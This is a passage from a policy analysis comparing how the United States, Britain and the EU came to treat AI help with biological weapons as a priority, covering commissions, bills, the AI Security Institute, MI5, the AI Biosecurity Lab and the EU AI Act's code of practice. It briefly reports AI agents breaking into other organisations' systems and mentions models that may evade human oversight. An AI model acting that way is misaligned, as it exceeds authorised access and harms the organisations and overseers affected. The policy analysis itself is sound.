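Misuse was one of three lines of work in 2023. In the final report, it is the last section of a chapter on out-innovating competitors and has a single recommendation. The change of administration in January 2025 may have contributed to this shift but cannot fully explain it, because the staff papers of January 2024 had already put competition first.

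The section on misuse is nevertheless more demanding than anything in the interim report. The commissioners wanted a new body to enforce DNA screening, modernise the programme that controls listed pathogens and license high-containment laboratories. They had found that many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity regarded the work as peripheral to their main jobs. Officials had taken 13 years to update their guidance on DNA screening. The United States had the largest biodefence system of the three, but apparently no agency was committed to a central part of it, so spending is a poor measure of its readiness.

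The commissioners wanted to put this body in the Commerce Department, which promotes industry, rather than the health department, where most of the biodefence money went. In effect, they accepted compulsory DNA screening, one of the main requests from Hopkins and colleagues. They did not call for compulsory tests of AI models in this section, and they treated AI-designed proteins as only one of several reasons to update the rules.

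*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes the same meeting of biology and AI, which it calls "bioconvergence", but puts the danger first. It warns that abilities once limited to state programmes are becoming available to others, and its chapters cover preventing, detecting, tracing and responding to biological threats. Both groups of authors expect great benefits from biotechnology, so their different priorities probably owe a good deal to the jobs they had been doing. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, for example, had been President Biden's homeland security adviser.

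### What became of the bills

In April 2024 four senators wrote to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI, proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models and the hardware behind them. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, called the proposal the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The senators defined these as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear, all of them already recognised kinds of attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on loss of control, welcomed the proposal but, in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), asked the senators to add the danger of autonomous systems that people cannot control, even when users mean well. The letter had no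 legal force, although AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* labels it "enacted".

Legislators who preferred to wait could find experts who agreed with them. In August 2024, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that specialists at OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere did not think current chatbots raised the risk of a bioweapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, called making such weapons "very complex, very complicated". Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins replied, in effect, that officials should listen to developers about what the next generation of models might do.

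The commission had more success with its other ideas. It reported in its *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) that several had already become law with bipartisan support. After the final report, members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would set up a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy.

The three Senate bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in November 2026 divide between competition and threat:

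| Bill | What it would do | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4069 | Have NIST set standards that make biological data ready for AI models | Competition |
| S. 3952 | Have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and guard against the use of AI to develop CBRN threats | Both |
| S. 4363 | Have the next biodefence threat assessment cover engineering biology and ways to modernise biosecurity powers | Threat |

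Of the three bills, S. 4069, which is meant to help AI developers, most clearly reflects the commission's work, because it closely resembles the final report's recommendation on biological data. None of the three had become law. The Congressional Research Service presents them as ideas that the next Congress might consider, and notes that no federal law gives the government broad regulatory powers over AI or its use in biology.

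Compulsory DNA screening has had the widest support. The Johns Hopkins center was asking Congress for it in 2023, and AI companies and DNA suppliers backed it in the open letter of June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation also lists Gerald Parker, formerly of the Trump White House, among the signatories. Anthropic went further that month and proposed that developers answer to a government agency and test their models for catastrophic risks, the first of which it listed as biological weapons.

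The November policy gave the signatories part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress. That may make a law less likely, since members can now tell supporters that the government has acted. The Congressional Research Service lists continued deference to the White House among Congress's options.

NSCEB is some evidence for Allison's view that organisations turn new problems into versions of their usual work. Congress had asked it how the United States could lead in biotechnology, and it treated AI mainly as a means to that end. This made the use of AI in biology prominent in Washington, but mostly as an industry to develop. In Congress, attention to the risk that AI would help someone make a biological weapon depended more on individual senators and outside experts, who had no standing body whose main job was to maintain that attention.

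The legal version of the readiness explanation is weaker. It explains why presidents worked through research grants, but not why Congress still had not passed a law by 2026. Congress could have placed a duty on every AI developer and DNA supplier in the country, and it had proposals from both parties and, by then, the public support of leading companies in both industries.

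## The United Kingdom: high prominence with a smaller biodefence system

British ministers needed no new law to act on AI biological risk, and by the end of 2023 they had a public body that tested chatbots for dangerous abilities, including biological ones. The US Congress spent more than three years on the issue without passing a law. The United Kingdom spent less than a sixth as much on biodefence as the United States, and its biosecurity strategy of June 2023 presented AI only as an opportunity. Concern about the risk entered British policy through a small team of AI specialists with links to the intelligence services, and the biodefence laboratories became publicly involved later.

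### The Taskforce and the summit

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large models behind chatbots. Ministers wanted it to strengthen Britain's AI industry, bring AI into public services and make the technology safe. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times that spring for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers to test the most capable models.

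Three members of the Taskforce's advisory board worked in national security. Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other members included Bengio, Christiano, Clifford and a leading family doctor. None of them was known as a specialist in biological weapons. Yet the Taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, gave two examples of danger: AI that became better at writing software could worsen cyber threats, and AI that became better at modelling biology could worsen biological ones.

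The security advisers help explain why the Taskforce treated AI as a matter of national security, but they explain less about why it picked biology, because GCHQ's expertise is in hacking and codes.

Later that month the government limited the agenda of its planned summit to two dangers: misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as examples, and loss of control. On 26 October Sunak said in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and announced an AI Safety Institute to continue the Taskforce's work.

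On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. The main passage on danger refers to biology only once, where the signatories say they are "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The declaration also covers bias, privacy and disinformation, but it does not mention biological weapons.

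As host, Britain needed the United States and China to sign the same text, which gave it a good reason to choose biology. Most governments belong to the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and none defends such weapons in public. Agreement on free speech or surveillance would have been much harder. Britain could therefore have chosen biology for diplomatic reasons even if it had had no weapons scientists.

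### What the chemical and biological team does

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. It had asked leading chatbots more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions, which tested knowledge rather than laboratory skill, and several answered about as well as people with doctorates.

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* describes a team that studies what AI models can do in scientific research and in chemical and biological misuse, and how well technical safeguards reduce the danger. Governments and AI developers use the results to make decisions. The team includes machine learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and "long-standing chem-bio policy specialists". The presence of these policy specialists suggests that the institute recruited from the older biodefence system, though the advertisement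 does not give their previous employers or the dates they joined.

The engineer would build systems for testing language models, AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and specialist biological software. The team evidently looks beyond chatbots, but a line in a job advertisement is weak evidence that it regularly reviews biological design tools, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the institute to do.

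Little else about its methods is public. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas: dual-use science, hacking, crime, autonomous systems, the effects of AI on society, and manipulation. The agenda describes the hacking work at length, including more than 80 automated tests, but the institute withholds the details of its dual-use science work, according to a footnote. Biology therefore has far fewer published tests than hacking, whatever effort the institute gives each.

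The biologists probably work in much the same way as the hacking team. The hacking team's researchers first work with security officials to identify ways an attack might cause serious harm. They then work out which abilities a model would need to help, and write automated tests for those abilities. Automated tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, so specialists then question it directly. The institute also plans uplift studies, for which the chemical and biological team's behavioural scientists would be useful.

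When the institute chooses its subjects, it considers how severe a risk is, how much the most advanced AI adds to it, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to deliver the remedy. The last criterion favours subjects on which the state knows things that companies don't, such as weapons. This is good evidence for the readiness explanation, but only for the later period. The agenda uses the name that the institute adopted in February 2025, so it was published well over a year after ministers chose biology.

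### The new name and the defence laboratory

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would focus on, followed by cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

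Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. This could give biology a larger share of the institute's attention even if the institute hired no more biologists. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, so the renaming seems to have confirmed an existing priority.

The same announcement introduced a partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory at Porton Down. If biodefence capacity had led Britain to prioritise the risk, we would expect Dstl to have been involved beforehand. The press release used the future tense, saying that the institute "will also partner" with Dstl to assess the risks of the most advanced AI. Kyle's letter used the present tense, saying that the institute's staff "collaborate closely" with Dstl on what advanced AI can do in dual-use science.

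Two secretive organisations could hardly develop a close working relationship in ten days, so some co-operation probably began before the announcement, though neither document gives a starting date. The Taskforce had named biology as a danger 17 months before the renaming, and Sunak had spoken of biological weapons nearly 16 months before it.

| Date | AI policy | Biodefence bodies |
|---|---|---|
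| June 2023 | Hogarth takes over the Taskforce | Biosecurity strategy presents AI only as an opportunity |
| September 2023 | Taskforce gives biology as an example of danger | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; the institute opens | |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Government announces the Dstl partnership |
| October 2026 | MI5's centre; AI Biosecurity Lab | Health and animal disease agencies and Dstl join the lab in a national initiative |

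Dstl's scientists might have advised the Taskforce privately in 2023. Van Someren's job made him an obvious link, and secret work would not appear in the table. But private advice would not explain why the government's own biosecurity specialists did not list AI among the dangers in their strategy that June. The public evidence suggests that ministers set the priority first and brought in Dstl afterwards. That counts against closeness as the reason Britain took up the risk, although the partnership may well have helped to keep it on the agenda.

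### MI5's centre and its director general's ranking

MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, changed his public emphasis within a year. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. The future danger he discussed at most length was autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported. On 13 October 2026 he gave the greatest weight to bioweapons.

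McCallum ranked only the ways people might misuse AI. He discussed systems that could out-think people separately, as a risk "beyond misuse", so he did not place bioweapons above loss of control. Still, British biodefence changed little between the two speeches, while the public evidence changed considerably. The large studies of novices, the press reports of dangerous answers and Anthropic's account of misuse all appeared in 2026. Test results and incidents therefore explain the change of emphasis better than institutions do.

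MI5 nevertheless responded as it had to earlier threats, by setting up an assessment centre. The AI Threat Assessment Centre is its third, after centres for terrorism and threats from foreign states, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which summarises a Politico report. It combines expertise from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ. McCallum wants one body to weigh the evidence so that agencies do not give ministers conflicting assessments, and ministers will decide how to respond.

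Although McCallum worries most about bioweapons, the reports of his speech do not name Dstl or the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) among the centre's contributors. The list may be incomplete, since Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) says only that the centre draws on "a range of bodies". But police, computer security specialists and AI testers would have to ask someone else whether an AI-designed pathogen was plausible. The AI Security Institute's biologists could probably answer, which would make them the link between MI5 and weapons expertise.

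McCallum's words are also weak evidence of how MI5 spends its money. Its hostile-state cases have quadrupled in ten years, and it devotes more of its resources to foreign powers than at any time in the Cold War. It has only begun to treat technological threats as one of its main areas of work, alongside terrorism and hostile states.

The heads of all three intelligence agencies briefed the Cabinet on AI that autumn, according to *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz about a report in The Times. One of the three was Keast-Butler, who had joined the Taskforce's board in 2023. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review, not a response to an imminent threat. McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw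 warning signs and did too little.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Eleven days after McCallum's speech, and shortly before the Budget, the government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. It allocates £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to monitoring biological threats and developing treatments for priority pathogens (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The initiative brings the lab together with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), Dstl and the life sciences industry. Officials are unlikely to have designed all this in 11 days, so the speech and the lab probably come from the same earlier decisions.

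According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing models for dangerous abilities, which is not among the lab's first tasks. Earlier detection would help as much against a natural flu as against an engineered virus. The Cabinet Office justifies the lab partly by the danger that AI could "lower barriers to harmful activity" and partly by the opportunities AI creates for science. A researcher measuring prominence could reasonably count the £100 million as either a response to AI biological risk or ordinary biodefence that uses AI.

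The £165 million may well cover several years, and is small next to the more than £1.5 billion a year that Britain was already spending on biological security. In June 2025 the government promised £1 billion, six times the £165 million, to the animal disease laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey run by APHA, one of the lab's main partners. The Independent's *New biosecurity centre to tackle pandemics and animal disease gets £1bn funding* reports that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, had warned of a "very high" risk that the site would fail. The rebuilt centre will not be fully open until 2033–34.

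Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that up to £200 million of the government's headline figure of up to £300 million comes from two AI companies, in credits and model access rather than cash. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind programme for biological defence. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide access to its AI models of biology.

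Credits let the lab's scientists use a company's models for free, but the lab cannot use them to pay a virologist's salary. Two-thirds of the headline sum can therefore be spent only with the donors. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, this is in tension with a statement by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026): "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

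### Political choice, a small system or company influence

The political explanation is that British leaders wanted a role in AI and found one in safety. Britain is behind the United States and China in building the most advanced models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, Bloomberg, 2026) describes a strategy of acting as an "honest broker" that monitors the technology, with new institutions outside existing departments. This fits well with 2023, when Sunak changed the Taskforce's purpose within months and hosted a summit that both the United States and China attended.

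The political explanation is stronger if it rests on Britain's place in the world than on Sunak's ambition, which cannot explain what happened after he lost office in July 2024. Keir Starmer's government put chemical and biological weapons first when it renamed the institute, and Andy Burnham's funded the lab. Both governments had the same reason as Sunak to look for an international role, because Britain's position had not changed. Okaz reports that the government hopes to use the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in 2027 to seek a global code for AI.

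A leader in search of a role could have held a summit on jobs or elections, so that motive does not explain why ministers chose biology. They chose it partly because they needed to find common ground with China, and probably also because lists of dangers were already circulating among companies and the White House in July 2023.

Another explanation is that Britain's system is small, so someone with a new concern has few offices to approach. An adviser who convinced Hogarth in 2023 had the support of someone who reported to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute still advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and it works with both Dstl and MI5's new centre. An American raising the same concern might have had to approach several departments.

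The few people who made the decision in 2023 were in charge of AI policy, and few of them worked in biodefence. Britain's biosecurity officials were numerous and spread across many bodies. The small number of decision-makers explains why the decision was fast, and it would have had the same effect for almost any worry that reached Hogarth's team. This explanation applies less each year because ministers keep involving more bodies. AI biological risk now involves the institute, the lab, MI5's centre, Dstl, and the health and animal disease agencies.

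Company influence is the most uncomfortable explanation. Clifford was the prime minister's AI adviser before he joined Anthropic, where he now leads international affairs. When the government announced the lab, he praised its "foresight" on Anthropic's behalf. The renaming in February 2025 also coincided with an agreement between Anthropic and the government to explore using AI in public services. These links mean that the companies had easy access to the government, but they are not evidence that a company told ministers to worry about bioweapons.

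Critics can object that OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting a body meant to defend the country against misuse of their own products. Both companies gain a prestigious government user, and scientists who have built their methods around a model may find it hard to stop using it when the credits run out. The more serious danger is that ministers who rely on the companies' help will hesitate to impose legal duties on them.

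The companies are giving credits to scientists who will look for outbreaks, while the AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models, is to receive another £120 million of public money, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. People who think companies should pay for the risks they create have reason to welcome the credits, although this contribution is voluntary and takes the form of the companies' own product.

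The lab also fits the companies' existing policy of vetting users before giving them advanced abilities, because government scientists are among the easiest users to approve. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this vetting through trusted access programmes.

The companies' support for regulation is harder to judge. The law that their chief executives requested in June 2026 would mostly bind companies that sell DNA. In Britain, the institute still tests models by agreement with developers and relies on them for early access. If its chemical and biological team found that a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic gave novices serious help, ministers would have to press a company whose credits the AI Biosecurity Lab was using.

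## The European Union: a security risk handled under product law

The British government tests AI models by agreement with the companies that make them, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those companies if they neglect the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission has no authority over national security, so European officials could act only by treating this risk as a product safety problem.

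### What the treaties allow

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only where its member states have given it the power, a principle known as conferral. Article 4(2) leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A European commissioner who learned that a terrorist group was using a chatbot to plan an attack could not put the group under surveillance or order a defence laboratory to examine the chatbot, because national governments make those decisions.

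She would have far more power over the chatbot as a product. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Union replace differing national rules with common ones when the differences get in the way of trade. Lawmakers based the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mainly on this article. In its recitals, they give its purpose as improving the internal market and warn that some member states were already considering their own rules. If France required tests for weapons knowledge and Germany did not, a company would face two sets of rules for one chatbot.

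This power has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing for trade. Lawmakers who want to protect Europeans from a danger therefore need to explain how common rules would also help the market.

National governments made sure that the AI Act would not bind their own armed forces and intelligence services. According to a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the last stage of the talks. It excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not the harm it could do. The Act therefore covers a commercial chatbot even if the main worry about it is biological attack, but not software that a defence ministry uses only to plan against such an attack.

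The same post, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court and that national security will be hard to tell from public security. That ambiguity gave lawmakers some flexibility, and they listed public security, but not national security, among the things that a very capable AI model might harm.

### From systemic risk to bioweapons

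The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use, so that software for choosing job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. Chatbots were hard to classify this way because people use them for many different purposes. During 2023 negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

A risk is systemic in this sense if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union's market, and can spread widely through the companies that build on those models. Lawmakers counted harm to public health as a kind of market impact, so an epidemic meets the market condition.

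The first condition is harder to meet and resembles the idea of uplift. If a novice could get the same help from a search engine or an old chatbot, a company could argue that the risk was not specific to its new model. It could cite the laboratory trial of February 2026, which found no clear uplift on its main measure.

No binding article of the Act mentions biological weapons. The reference to CBRN risks is in the preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties. Much of the preamble's list of risks, which the European Commission's *Recital 110* reproduces, matches the White House commitments of July 2023. The last item, a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", appears in the G7 code of conduct of October 2023 but not in the White House commitments, so negotiators probably copied the G7 version. The Union takes part in the G7, and Commission officials had helped to negotiate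 that code.

Under the Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. The Act has no equivalent of Biden's lower threshold for biological models, and the protein model ESM3 was trained with too little computing to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. ESM3 is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose anyway. The Commission can also classify smaller general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, but not specialised ones. The strictest European rules therefore apply to advanced chatbots but not to most biological design tools.

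Article 55 requires companies with such models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack (CSET, 2025). The article does not specify what these duties mean for biology, so the Commission asked outside experts to spell this out in a code of practice.

### Six risks become four

The experts, whose chairs included several people from the British and international safety efforts, published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025. Their first draft listed six systemic risks. By the third draft, they had removed two of them, the use of AI to automate AI research and large-scale discrimination. CBRN stayed on the list throughout, as did loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

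The final text still covers the two missing risks, but in weaker forms. It lists automated AI research as a possible source of risk and includes it in the description of loss of control. Non-discrimination is one of many examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks.

The criteria in the code's appendix partly explain the choice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from the Act's definition, which concerns only the most advanced models. It adds characteristics that make a risk more likely to count, such as growing with a model's abilities, moving faster than countermeasures, being hard to reverse, or letting a few people do enormous damage. An engineered epidemic would have all of these. Discriminatory hiring software has few of them, and much older software can discriminate too. So the drafters had their own reasons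 for keeping bioweapons, although they also wrote that they had taken international approaches into account.

The code also differs from the recital in substance. The recital mentions only lower barriers to making and using weapons, while the code covers "attacks or accidents". The code also includes models that would significantly increase the impact malicious people could achieve, so it covers help to skilled groups as well as beginners.

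### What a signatory must do about CBRN

The full text of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out several steps for a signatory company that wants to release a more capable chatbot in Europe.

The company must always assess four specified systemic risks, including bioweapons, and work out for itself which others its model poses. It therefore cannot skip the assessment by arguing that an existing search engine would do as much harm. Staff then write scenarios describing how the model could contribute to an attack or accident.

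Next, companies gather outside information and test the model with methods at least as good as the best available. Examples include question sets, uplift studies with people, and stand-in tests for classified material. Testers have to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenarios could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A suitable tester might have a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Companies use the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

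Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a lot in biology, where few organisations combine experience of testing chatbots with knowledge of weapons and good security.

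The company also sets risk tiers, which are levels of ability that a model might reach. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. A company may use other criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for CBRN. The company itself decides which tier is unacceptable. As CSET points out, the benefit is that it has to decide beforehand and cannot quietly relax its standard when a release is due.

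The word "measurable" may cause disputes. Anthropic supports the code but no longer ties its CBRN thresholds to particular test results in advance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may have to decide whether that is good enough.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen model answers from each test. The company may black out only what national security law requires it to, which in biology might be the most important part.

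After releasing a model, companies have to report serious incidents, and the deadlines suit computer attacks better than epidemics. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Ten days is a long time at the start of an outbreak, and the period begins only when the company learns that its model was involved.

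A failed attempt would count at most as a near miss, which does not by itself require an incident report. The company would have to update its report on the model only if the attempt gave it reason to doubt its earlier judgement. Under these rules, a company that found users asking for weapons instructions, as OpenAI did, might still suspend the accounts without telling anyone in government.

### Who signed

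Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the CBRN duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act, but it must prove its compliance another way. According to CSET, signatories that follow the code can expect regulators to presume that they comply. Samwald and colleagues more cautiously describe following the code as less than conclusive evidence of compliance.

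The code asked for more than most companies were doing. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this has improved, because companies need to publish summaries of their reports only where that helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market.

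The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that the rules address. The Commission's first enforcement had more to do with computers than with CBRN. On 24 August the AI Office sent companies formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday.

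Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

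The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations. According to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

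None of these accounts mentions biological weapons, though Mätzler reports that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, which would include assessing CBRN risk. Regulators with new powers naturally start with harm that has already happened, and no one has reported a comparable biological incident in Europe. Even so, the Commission's announcements may not show which risks it works on first.

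### Hiring the expertise

If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. For CBRN risks it would need people who can recognise dangerous output, and it decided to hire outside contractors. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May 2025 that the Commission had invited bids. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the budget at €9.08 million for six contracts. The first covered CBRN, and the others covered cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, "sociotechnical" risks and software for testing AI agents.

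The CBRN contract went to a group led by FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does safety research. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), says the group will work with the AI Office for three years. It will set out how attacks might happen and how much help from a model would be too much. It will also build tests, try to get past companies' safeguards, and brief officials on new models. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test on which chatbots outscored experts, will develop the biological part. The group also includes SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling, and takes advice on threats from the research centre GovAI.

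If the Commission divided the money equally, which it may not have done, the CBRN contract is worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The whole sum is about 1 percent of the new money promised to Britain's AI Security Institute.

SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier saves money and makes American and European results easier to compare, but if SecureBio's tests miss something, both the US and the EU may miss it. The Commission did ask for tools that would remain private to it in its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This should make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the questions.

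The AI Office's staff has grown more slowly than the code's chairs wanted. In a statement accompanying the final code, they called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They complained that it was nobody's job to follow the latest developments in AI, and cited Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, as a model for recruitment. A year later the Commission added 38 people to the office, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Their work ranges from fake photographs to attacks on infrastructure.

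The office's scientific advisers are also mainly specialists in AI. The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent AI experts supports enforcement. In September 2026 the Commission said it was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

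### The Biotech Act

The AI Act does not cover the step where a design becomes a physical thing. The Commission tried to address that step in the European Biotech Act, proposed on 16 December 2025, though most of the proposal is about growth. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that Europe lags behind the United States and China in turning discoveries into products.

The biosecurity part would create a list of "biotechnology products of concern". Sellers, including online marketplaces, would have to screen, keep records and report, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

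The European Commission gives two reasons for these safeguards, preventing misuse and creating a level playing field. The second is a market argument, the kind best supported by the EU treaties. A DNA supplier that checks its customers has costs that a careless rival avoids, and may lose orders as a result. Common rules would remove that disadvantage. They would also apply more widely than the American policy of November 2026, because they would bind sellers regardless of the customer.

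The proposal takes a different approach to AI, which the Commission wants to make easier for biotechnology companies to use. Like other such lists, the proposal's list would also be poor at catching new designs. In April 2026 the proposal was still going through Parliament. Until Parliament and the member states adopt it, EU law does not require DNA suppliers to screen anything.

### Prominence without readiness, and a borrowed concern

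On one reading of this record, the Union made the risk prominent without being ready for it. The dates support that reading if readiness means expertise in biological threats.

| Date | Rules | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the AI Act, with CBRN in its preamble | |
| May 2025 | | Commission seeks outside testers |
| July 2025 | Code names CBRN among four risks | |
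| August 2025 | Companies' duties begin | |
| February 2026 | | FAR.AI's group announces its CBRN contract |
| July 2026 | Procedures for the Commission's own tests, as Sorainen (2026) reports | 38 more staff for the AI Office |
| August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | |
| September 2026 | | Commission confirms it is building test facilities |

Outside testers joined more than two years after lawmakers had named the danger. For its AI tests, the Commission publicly turned to private contractors rather than to its health emergency authority or to French and German weapons scientists, both of which defenders of the readiness explanation could point to.

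Still, the Commission was ready in another way, because its officials had spent decades writing safety rules for toys, machines and medical devices. They dealt with bioweapons through the same kind of rule, as the legal version of the readiness explanation predicted. The new test facilities do not contradict that explanation, because the Commission will use them to check products on sale and not to study weapons for their own sake. The Union's prominence is also uneven. It ranks first of the three for legal duties on AI companies, but a few million euros spread over six contracts would hardly place it first for spending.

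The harsher criticism is that the Union copied a concern it cannot test. The preamble did copy the concern, but this is less true of the code, whose drafters reasoned from their own criteria and broadened the definition of the risk. The criticism about testing was fair until early 2026. Since then the Commission has had a contract with people who can test for biological dangers, and since August it has had the power to make companies give access to their models.

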